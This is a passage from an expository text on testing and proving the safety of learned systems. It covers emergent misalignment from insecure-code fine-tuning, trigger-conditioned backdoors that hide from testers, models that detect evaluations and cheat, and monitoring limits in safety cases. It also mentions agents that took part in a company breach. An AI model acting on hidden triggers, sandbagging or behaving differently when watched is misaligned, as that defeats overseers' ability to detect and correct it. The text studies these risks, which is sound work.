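Several controls helped narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so fine-tuning on programming tasks alone was not enough. The effect also almost disappeared when users in the training data asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class. The flaws in the code therefore mattered less than the context, in which the assistant harmed users by giving them insecure code they had not asked for. Models trained to comply with harmful requests agreed to such requests more often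 than the models trained on insecure code, but gave far fewer misaligned answers to the ordinary questions.

Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. These models gave misaligned answers to other questions when the trigger was present, but almost never without it. Someone testing such a model without knowing the trigger would probably find nothing wrong.

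Later work has partly explained the effect. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found a pattern of activity inside the fine-tuned models that they associated with a "toxic persona". The models gave more misaligned answers when the researchers strengthened this pattern and fewer when they suppressed it. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour. These findings do not explain why training produced a general change when a narrow one would also have fitted the examples.

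Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues investigated that question with models fine-tuned on bad medical advice. To make a model give bad advice only about medicine, they had to penalise changes to its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, the models learned to misbehave generally, which fitted the data better for a given amount of change to the weights. This suggests that the training procedure's inductive bias favours general misbehaviour in these cases. But the effect was already known when they found this. When Betley's group surveyed experts before publication, most had not expected that training on insecure code would affect answers about anything else.

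## Verifying a learned system by testing

Betley and colleagues asked their fine-tuned model questions to find out what it had learned. This kind of testing doesn't require a theory of how training produced a hypothesis. Testers run the finished system on new inputs, count its failures and infer how often it will fail in use.

### A fresh test set

A bound based on training examples has to cover every hypothesis the algorithm could have chosen. With a fresh test set, the choice is already over, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to a single hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on n test examples differs from its risk by at most

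√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

With 10,000 test examples and 99% confidence, the limit on the gap between measured and true error is 1.6 percentage points. With 10,000 training examples instead, the limit is 3.7 points for conjunctions over 20 features and far above 100 for a network that fills a one-megabyte file. The test-set limit is the same for both because its formula does not include the size of the hypothesis class.

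Teams usually test more than once. If they choose all 1,000 models before testing any of them, the union bound raises the limit only to 2.5 points. Reusing the test set raises the limit more when each result influences the next model. If a team learns only whether each model passed and changes the model based on that result, then after 100 rounds it could have arrived at any of 2¹⁰⁰ models, depending on the results, and the bound has to cover them all.

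| Use of 10,000 test examples | Limit on the gap, 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| One model, tested once | 1.6 points |
| 1,000 models, all fixed before testing | 2.5 points |
| 100 rounds of pass-or-fail answers | 6.1 points |
| 1,000 rounds of pass-or-fail answers | 18.7 points |

A team can make its test score misleading by checking 1,000 rules against the same test set. Suppose there are two labels, and the team makes each rule by tossing a coin for every possible input. It asks only whether each rule gets more than half of the test examples right, reverses the rules that don't, and combines all 1,000 by majority vote. Every rule now does slightly better than chance on the test set, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The combination gets about 60% of the test examples right but only 50% of new cases. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind on competition leaderboards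 in 2015. They proposed publishing a new score only if it clearly beats the best one so far, which reveals less about the test labels.

In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues examined whether years of reuse had spoiled the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They collected new images, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and tested existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models that scored best on the old images generally scored best on the new ones too, and their lead over weaker models was, if anything, larger. If researchers had tuned their models to the old test images, the lead should have shrunk. Recht's group concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

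The new test's difficulty depended on how the researchers used paid workers' judgements of which images showed a given object. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the 11.7-point ImageNet drop to noise in those judgements, leaving about 3.6 points unexplained after correction. So the best-known case of a failed replication is mostly evidence of how hard it is to draw a second sample from the same distribution. Fresh tests of language models face a more direct threat, because questions posted online can end up in the training text.

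### The rule of three

A system that has never failed a test may still fail in use. Suppose it has passed n independent trials. If its failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that gives this record at least a 5% chance satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to ln 20 / n, or about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*: after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence.

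After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate may still be 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 failures a day for a system that people use a million times a day. A mushroom picker needs three million trials without passing a poisonous mushroom as edible to show that the chance of doing so is below one in a million. One such mistake raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trials.

The rule gives a much tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality, which would only limit the error rate to 2.2% after 3,000 trials without a failure. Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for error rates near one half, where random fluctuations are largest, while a record without failures suggests a rate near zero. But the rule requires that someone can recognise every failure and that the trials are independent draws from the inputs the system will meet in use.

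In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as that, a company would need about

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years. A single fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, even if the cars were in fact safer than people. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

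Less serious accidents are easier to study because they are more common. Kalra and Paddock counted 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers, so the same formula requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury. Evidence about injuries is evidence about deaths only if the two are correlated in self-driving cars as they are in ordinary ones. Strictly, the count starts again with every change to the software, since the new version is a different hypothesis. A company that updates its cars every few months can include miles driven before an update only by arguing that the update didn't make the cars less safe.

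### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

The rule of three uses only the fact that each trial passed. With a language model, testers can also measure how close each trial came to failing, because the model assigns a probability to every possible answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these near misses to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, whose models they tested.

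They define the *elicitation probability* of a query as the probability that the model's answer to it shows some unwanted behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 will almost always pass a single trial. But people send a deployed model far more queries than its testers did, and the worst of those queries is likely to be worse than any in the test. Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions and large n

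−ln p(n) = C · n^(−k)

Jones and colleagues estimate the constants C and k from the ten worst queries in the test and then apply the formula to a larger n.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in 100 million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, one query in 10,000 will have a probability above one in 100, and one in 100,000 will have a probability above one in ten. Evaluators could therefore test 1,000 queries, see no failures, and still forecast that 100,000 queries will include one that the model answers badly about one time in ten.

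In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, because some forecasts were far off.

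Most of these figures concern the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but only a stand-in for useful instructions. In a smaller experiment with whole answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether at least one query would succeed more than half the time. Forecasts of whether a model would choose power-seeking or similar options in multiple-choice questions were also fairly accurate, though a model may act differently without a list of options.

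The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as later queries. Attackers who change their queries after a refusal break this assumption, as do users who find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues also checked their forecasts only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. They expect the same line to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked this. Because the line depends on ten queries, another test set could give a noticeably different forecast.

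Measuring elicitation probabilities for whole answers takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable next token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

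Researchers have used *importance sampling* to estimate the probability of rare harmful answers with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 samples from the original model with no harmful answers would show only that the rate is probably below 0.6%. But harmless changes to the wording of a request could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording does not reliably predict the probability for others.

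### Checking that no better rule exists

A test set can show that a rule is wrong 30% of the time, but not whether another rule in the class would have done much better. A client who pays an outside firm to train a model may want to know whether a high error rate is due to noisy data or poor work. In 2021, Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff studied this problem, which they called *PAC verification*. A verifier with few examples exchanges messages with a prover who has more data but may be dishonest. If the prover is honest, the verifier must, with high probability, accept a rule whose error rate is close to the lowest in the class. If the prover is dishonest, the verifier must be very unlikely to accept a rule that is much worse, whatever the prover does.

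Rules that classify mushrooms by cap width show how verification can take little work. Suppose the prover proposes the rule that caps wider than 40 millimetres are poisonous. It adds that 3% of all mushrooms are poisonous but have narrower caps, and 3% are edible but have wider ones. If these figures are right, the rule's risk is 6%. A rule with a higher limit still mislabels the poisonous mushrooms with narrow caps, and a rule with a lower limit still mislabels the edible ones with wide caps, so every rule in the class has a risk of at least 3%. The verifier can therefore confirm that the proposed rule's risk is at most twice that of the best rule by checking two frequencies, without searching for the best rule.

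Goldwasser and her three coauthors extended this idea to a class whose rules combine d such limits in separate regions. Learning a rule from this class takes a number of examples proportional to d, but their verifier needs a number that grows only with √d. For another class, the prover has to choose inputs and ask for their labels, while the verifier needs only random examples. They also constructed a class for which verifying takes almost as many examples as learning.

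Ronitt Rubinfeld and Arsen Vasilyan studied another reason to doubt a learner's result. Many fast algorithms are proven to come close to the lowest risk only if the inputs follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve in many dimensions. No finite sample can confirm that the inputs do. If all the inputs came from a vast but finite list of points drawn from a bell curve, a sample of them would look the same as one drawn from the curve itself.

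In *testable learning*, which Rubinfeld and Vasilyan introduced in 2022, a program checks the data only for the properties that the learner's guarantee depends on. If the program accepts the data, the learned hypothesis must, with high probability, be nearly as good as the best in its class, whatever the distribution. If the inputs do follow the assumed distribution, the program must accept with high probability. Klivans and colleagues later adapted these two requirements to distribution shift.

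For linear rules and bell-curve inputs, the check again compares averages of products of features, this time with the values a bell curve would give. For any fixed accuracy, checking and learning together take time polynomial in the number of features, as learning alone does. For monotone rules and for convex regions, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that the running time grows much faster with the check than when the assumption is taken on trust. Testing for harmful shift has the same effect for monotone rules.

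### Outside the test conditions

All these methods rely on how a system behaves under test conditions. Santos-Grueiro (2026) emphasises in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that no finite set of tests can distinguish two systems that behave identically under those conditions and differ only outside them.

Even ordinary software can rarely be tested on every case. A program with 60 independent yes-or-no branches has more than 10¹⁸ paths, and trying them all at a million tests per second would take about 36,500 years. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, use this comparison to argue that any claim about a language model's overall reliability is an inductive prediction and requires assumptions about how errors are distributed. Their argument is too strong for a random sample of the inputs in use, since the rule of three holds however the errors are distributed.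 It is right about future use, because nobody can sample next year's queries today.

Language models may also behave differently because they are being tested. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organisation METR, says that models are starting to cheat more and to learn when someone is evaluating them. The evaluator then has to guess how a model that recognises a test would behave without one.

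### Safety cases

No single test settles whether a system is safe, so developers combine tests into a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. Google DeepMind's safety framework of September 2025 calls for a review of such a case before the company releases a model that has reached certain levels of dangerous capability. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted arguments that an advanced AI system is safe into four kinds: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, other measures would stop it from causing one, it would behave well even though it could do harm, or credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

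The tests that developers ran in 2026 supply evidence for several of these steps. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes some that measure what a system can do, some that look for bad behaviour, and others that examine a company's safety procedures. If a model turns out to be very good at hacking, the developer can no longer argue that it is unable to help a criminal. The developer may then train it to refuse requests for such help, in which case the argument depends on tests of those refusals.

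Combining test results requires assumptions that the tests do not establish. Suppose a model attempts nothing harmful in 3,000 trials, which gives 95% confidence that it attempts harm in at most 0.1% of uses. A monitoring program catches all of 300 staged attempts, which gives 95% confidence that it misses at most 1% of such attempts. Multiplying the two limits gives at most one uncaught attempt in 100,000 uses, but only if the monitor catches real attempts as reliably as staged ones. If it misses all the real attempts, the limit is still 0.1%. Confidence that both limits hold is also only 90%, because each has a 5% chance of being wrong.

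The rule of three does not apply when a developer repairs a model and repeats the same trials until it passes them all, because the developer has used those trials to choose the model. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before a release. A developer who works this way needs new trials after the last repair.

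### Who runs the tests

On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), from the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of groups that test AI systems. Several companies had already promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. One signatory, David Duvenaud, told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*, that companies should not be "grading their own homework". The signatories want evaluators to be independent of the companies, to come from several organisations with different expertise, to be able to publish their methods and findings, and to be protected from retaliation, including through funding that continues after an unflattering result. They also ask that evaluators get the same access as a company's own senior risk assessors.

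The letter sets conditions for access and independence. Other sources say that evaluators lack resources. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls charitable funding for this work unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes a common fund that the companies would pay into.

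An evaluator's access to a model determines which of the methods above they can use. Anyone who can send queries to the model can apply the rule of three. Importance sampling, as Angell and colleagues practise it, requires altering the model's internal activity and reading its output probabilities. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues requires queries that resemble real use, and the company holds the records of such queries.

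In November 2026 OpenAI named four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo and choose which staff Apollo's assessors speak to, and Transluce may use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but some of these limits appear in the assessors' own announcements. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts the evaluators' independence because many of the Forum's members share staff, board members and funders with one another or with the industry. Agreement among evaluators with such ties is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected ones, though the ties do not show that any particular result is wrong.

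Mother Jones also describes how three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated OpenAI after its agents worked together in a July 2026 breach at the AI company Hugging Face. The researchers had six days on site and far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that these agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

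## Verifying a learned system by proof

Unlike a test, a mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated set, even an infinite one. But a proof needs a specification, and for most learned systems nobody has a complete one.

### The specification problem

Suppose a program has to decide whether a camera image shows a pedestrian. A complete specification would give the right answer for every possible image, including images of people behind umbrellas, reflections in shop windows and faces on posters. If somebody could write this specification in a form a computer could evaluate, it could do the job itself. People train networks for this task because they can't write such a specification.

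Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, presents this difficulty as an "Enumeration Paradox". Yao argues that people use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules, yet teaching a rule safely requires comprehensive examples, which only someone with the full list could produce. Yao concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. The first premise is right, but people can recognise cases of a rule without being able to state it. For example, they label photographs of pedestrians fairly reliably without a definition. Such examples will never be comprehensive, so they cannot guarantee correct results on unusual images, but this is the ordinary problem of induction and involves no contradiction.

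Many useful requirements also describe only part of a system's behaviour, and people can state these precisely. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes dozens of them. It covers an annual contest in which research teams enter *verifiers*, programs that try to prove or refute statements about neural networks.

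The most common requirement is stability under small changes. For a given image x and a small number ε, the label must stay the same however the colour values change, provided that none changes by more than ε:

h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

One set of problems uses photographs with 3,072 colour values and sets ε to a single step of brightness. Each value can rise by a step, fall by a step or stay the same, so one photograph can have about 5 × 10¹⁴⁶⁵ altered versions. That is too many to test, but a proof can cover them all. The requirement is only that the label stays the same across these versions, so a network that labels a pedestrian as a lamp post may still be proved to meet it.

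Another requirement is monotonicity, which means that raising an input must never lower the output. When database software uses a network to estimate how many records a search will return, widening the search should not lower the estimate. Engineers can also set limits on outputs. For example, the settings a network proposes for a power grid should not overload a transmission line by more than a stated tolerance.

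When the inputs are sentences, even stability is hard to specify. In one set of problems, a small network has to recognise when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is human, and a second network deals with medical questions. Nobody can list every way of asking, so the designers generated rewordings of each question, used a language model to turn each rewording into 30 numbers, and took the smallest box that contained the results. The network must give the right answer for every point in the box. In 662 of 1,080 boxes, the winning verifier found a point where the network gives the wrong answer. But a box can contain points that correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample may be harmless. It can also leave out rewordings that nobody generated, so a proof may not cover every way a user might ask the question.

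### A proof by cases

Many neural networks consist of *ReLU units*. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with two inputs and two such units is small enough to verify by hand:

f(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x), with x and y between 0 and 1

Suppose the specification is that the output never exceeds 1. The quickest method is to work out a range for each quantity in turn. Both x − y and y − x lie between −1 and 1, so each unit outputs at most 1, and the total is at most 2. These *interval bounds* are correct but too loose to prove the claim, because they are calculated as if the two units were independent, although both can't be positive at once.

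Splitting the problem by the sign of x − y removes the slack. If x is at least y, the second unit outputs 0 and the total is x − y. If x is less than y, the total is y − x. Both totals are at most 1, so the true maximum is 1.

A third method avoids splitting by putting a straight line above each unit's graph. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives

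f(x, y) ≤ (x − y + 1)/2 + (y − x + 1)/2 = 1

The straight lines are enough here because x and y cancel, but not for ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(x + y − 1), where they give only the upper bound x + 1/2, which can be as high as 1.5. Finding the true maximum requires considering the sign of each unit's input. The output in the four cases is 0, x − y, x + y − 1 or 2x − 1, and none of these exceeds 1.

| Network | Interval bound | Straight-line bound | True maximum |
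|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(x + y − 1) | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

If the signs of k units can vary independently, there are 2ᵏ cases. Researchers have long tested verification methods on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each of its networks has 300 units, and so up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

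Verifiers avoid most of these cases. If the bounds show that a unit's input stays positive throughout the region, that unit needs no split. Guy Katz and four colleagues introduced another way to avoid splits in *Reluplex* (2017), a verifier that handled networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. According to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), a network is a set of linear equations apart from the units' two-way behaviour, and standard software solves such equations easily. Reluplex works with the equations first and splits a unit into cases only when it has to. People can also shorten some proofs by first working out how a network does its task.

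### Why no method is fast for every network

As Großmann notes in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. An efficient verifier for every such network would therefore efficiently solve the colouring puzzle that makes three-term rules hard to learn.

One can see why by turning a logical puzzle into a network. The puzzle has yes-or-no variables and a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find values that make every clause true. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no. The unit ReLU(c − a − b) then outputs 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. With one such unit per clause, let

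y₁ = 1 − (sum of the clause units)

This equals 1 if every clause is true and is 0 or less otherwise. The network also accepts values between 0 and 1, which could make y₁ equal 1 without solving the puzzle. A second output detects them by adding up, over all variables,

y₂ = sum of [ ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) ]

Each term is 0 if the variable is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The specification "whenever y₂ is 0, y₁ is below 1" holds exactly if the puzzle has no solution. Anyone who could verify such specifications quickly could therefore quickly solve all puzzles of this kind, which are NP-complete.

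A single input can show that a network violates a specification, and anyone can check it by running the network. There may be no short evidence that the network satisfies the specification, because the proof may have to go through exponentially many cases.

A verifier can still be fast on particular networks. Ladner and colleagues' competition included 100 networks of this type, built from random puzzles with up to 100 variables. Four verifiers gave the right answer for all of them.

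### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The organisers of the 2026 competition ran 13 verifiers on the same problems and presented the results in July. The main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting. It settled 3,164 questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results for some tasks.

| Task | Parameters per network | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
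|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Questions to chatbots | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifiers have improved greatly on the aircraft questions. In the original work, each question took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The specifications are still only partial. In a separate set of 50 monotonicity questions about networks of this kind, four verifiers found a counterexample every time.

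The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is about 1,800 times as large as the transformers, yet the winner proved every statement about it. Some of those statements allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves the sign of most units fixed. *Transformers*, the type of network behind today's language models, contain operations harder to bound than ReLU. The networks in the transformer task had to be very shallow and narrow, and the winner still did not resolve 77 of the 200 questions. The language model LLaMA2-70B has about 500 times as many parameters as VGG-16.

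These shares don't measure how often a typical network is stable, because the designers chose difficult questions. For the transformers, they left out photographs that a simple method could handle and those for which a search quickly found a counterexample.

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, provides more representative figures. He trained networks to be easy to verify, then ran the winning verifier on 10,000 test photographs from CIFAR-10 for each network. When colour values could change by up to two steps, one network classified 83.54% of the photographs correctly, and was both correct and provably stable on 66.04%. The verifier could not decide another 6.58% within 1,000 seconds each. With changes of up to eight steps, a network of the same design classified 57.19% correctly and was provably stable on 35.49%. Training the networks to be easy to verify made them less accurate. The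 combined network that Goldblum and colleagues tested on the same collection scored 93.9%, but without any such proofs.

Each proof also covers only the neighbourhood of one photograph. Predicting that about 66% of new photographs will have provably stable labels requires treating the 10,000 photographs as a random sample, so the prediction relies on the same statistical reasoning as testing.

### Errors in verifiers

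Verifiers are software and can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, fourth-placed NeuralSAT gave 94, and Agate, an early prototype, gave 955. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that garbled its counterexamples.

False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples. When verifiers disagree, the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another verifier produces an input that refutes it. A verifier called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 statements about the transformers and received full marks. No other verifier proved more than 123. ACT's result may be a real advance, but the designers had removed the photographs with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the remaining statements may not expose an unsound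 verifier. ACT also gave ten faulty answers on other tasks.

Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer running the network rounds after each operation, and the result can depend on the order of the operations. If an output is very close to the permitted limit, the specification may hold in exact arithmetic and fail on a particular machine. The organisers fixed one version of the software that runs the networks, which makes their verdicts reproducible, but they acknowledge that borderline cases could come out differently elsewhere.

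A long-term goal is to make every verifier output its proof in a form that a separate program can check, so that people no longer have to trust the verifier itself. This has become more pressing because language models now write verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the second-placed verifier, in two months, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It settled 3,108 questions, and the organisers found no wrong answers.

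### Rice's theorem

NP-completeness makes verification slow in the worst case, but an algorithm can still always finish it. This isn't true for programs in general. Henry Gordon Rice proved in the 1950s that if a property of behaviour holds for some programs and not others, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it holds.

The proof relies on Turing's theorem that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it stops. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) illustrates the proof with programs that must never open a safe. For any program M, we can write a new program that first simulates M, without letting it affect anything outside the simulation, and then opens the safe. The new program opens the safe if and only if M stops. An algorithm that could recognise all the programs that never open the safe could therefore also determine whether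 any given program stops, which Turing's theorem rules out.

Pérez-Acle also describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that no such number exists. Mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted this, so nobody can currently certify that the program is safe, although its code is only a few lines long.

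In their survey *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) call Rice's theorem an ideal tool for proving limits on AI, "within its assumptions", and conclude that results of this type rule out 100% guarantees of security. This conclusion is too broad, because the theorem concerns a single method that must work for all programs and doesn't prevent anyone from proving something about one program. For example, we can prove that a program that only prints "poisonous" and stops will never open a safe.

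The networks in the competition are also much simpler than programs in general. A trained network of this kind performs the same fixed list of operations on every input and then stops, and in practice it can receive only finitely many inputs, so one could in principle verify it by trying them all. But there are 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of the MNIST digits, and trying a billion a second would take more than 10¹⁸⁷¹ years. A proof by cases can take far less time because each case covers a vast number of images at once.

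The same applies to a language model that gives a single answer of limited length, although the numbers are even larger. Rice's theorem becomes more relevant when the model is part of an agent that writes and runs its own programs and can store any amount of information. Even then, the agent's operator can limit its time and memory.

### Impossibility claims in recent preprints

Several preprints from 2025 and 2026 use results like these to argue that nobody can verify that an AI system is safe. The scope of each argument depends on its assumptions.

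Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. He assumes that the programs may be arbitrary and may run forever, and that each verdict needs finite, machine-checkable evidence. Under these assumptions, running a program until it opens the safe can prove any violation of "never open the safe", but no system of evidence can clear every program that obeys the rule. For the rule "every request eventually gets an answer", evidence can establish neither all the violations nor all the cases of compliance, because a missing answer may still arrive and an answer today does not guarantee one tomorrow.

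With a time limit, every question becomes decidable, since the gatekeeper can run each program until the limit. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that is always right can't be much faster than this. If it were, a program could run the gatekeeper on the program's own code and still have time to do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicted.

Pérez-Acle does not claim that deployed agents fail, and simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that the difficulty comes from programs designed to cause it, not from typical ones. He also shows that a gatekeeper can use a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, instead of classifying every program. For example, it could reject any program whose code contains an instruction to open the safe, if the programming language offers no other way to open it. This would exclude the Goldbach program, which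 may well be harmless, but the exclusion would matter to few people.

Yao makes broader claims. One is that verifying a system's safety is coNP-complete, which is the counterpart of Katz and colleagues' result for the question of whether no counterexample exists. Yao assumes that the system's design can produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a large set of inputs, and that safety means causing no catastrophe on any input. The first assumption concerns everything the design could learn, but a verifier examines one trained network, which may be much easier to check than the worst one the design allows, as the competition's results show for small networks.

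Yao also argues that safe systems take up zero volume in the space of possible systems, so finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. The argument assumes that at least one safety rule depends on facts missing from the data, so training can't teach it. For other rules, the conclusion can fail. For example, if an engineer adds a final step that caps every output at 1, every setting of the weights satisfies the rule "the output never exceeds 1".

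Großmann collects further results of this kind. Pascal Bergsträßer and colleagues showed in 2026 that verifying simple properties of certain idealised transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Agarwal showed in the same year that deciding whether a system has any given non-trivial alignment property over all possible inputs is NP-hard for networks that process each input in a single pass, and undecidable for designs that can run any program. Großmann notes that these are worst-case results and leave open whether restricted systems are hard to verify.

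In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), Gabriel Melo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. They propose restricting how systems are built, using only operations with proven properties and requiring every system to stop after finitely many steps, so that the guarantee comes from the design. Programmers already rely on this idea. If every loop in a program has a fixed number of repetitions, the program always stops, even though no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop.

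The reply refutes the claim that undecidability makes safe AI impossible. It works best for properties that still hold when parts are combined, such as stopping in time or staying within a numerical range. Harmlessness may not be such a property, since two harmless steps can together do harm. A proof would also require a precise definition of harmlessness, which restricting the design does not provide.

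### Proofs about the physical world

In May 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a plan for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. In this plan, a world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a certainty.

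Andrew Dickson objected later that year that such a proof concerns symbols, and that its value in the physical world depends on how well the model matches that world. He argued that the dangers people worry about most, such as an engineered virus, involve systems like the human body that are far too complex to model in enough detail, and he doubted that anyone could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Supporters of the plan can answer that a model can allow for uncertainty and needn't be complete, and that engineers certify bridges with models that ignore most of what happens in steel. But engineers have tested those models on many bridges, and nobody has comparable experience with models of how a general-purpose AI system affects society.

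Großmann gives an example of how such a model can become outdated. An AI system helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. A new pathogen then emerges that depends on a closely related way of binding, and the same help becomes dangerous. A proof completed before the pathogen appeared would still be valid, but its world model would no longer be accurate.

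A small version of the plan already exists in Ladner and colleagues' competition. One task concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Nobody can specify mathematically which images the camera might produce, so researchers trained a second network to generate them from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. They then joined the two networks and set limits on the steering output. Nine of the 13 verifiers settled all 60 questions, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. The proofs cover every image that the second network can generate within the stated ranges. That network is itself a learned model, and people can find out only by testing whether a real camera would produce other images, for instance on a wet taxiway at dusk.

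## Limits on explaining a learned function

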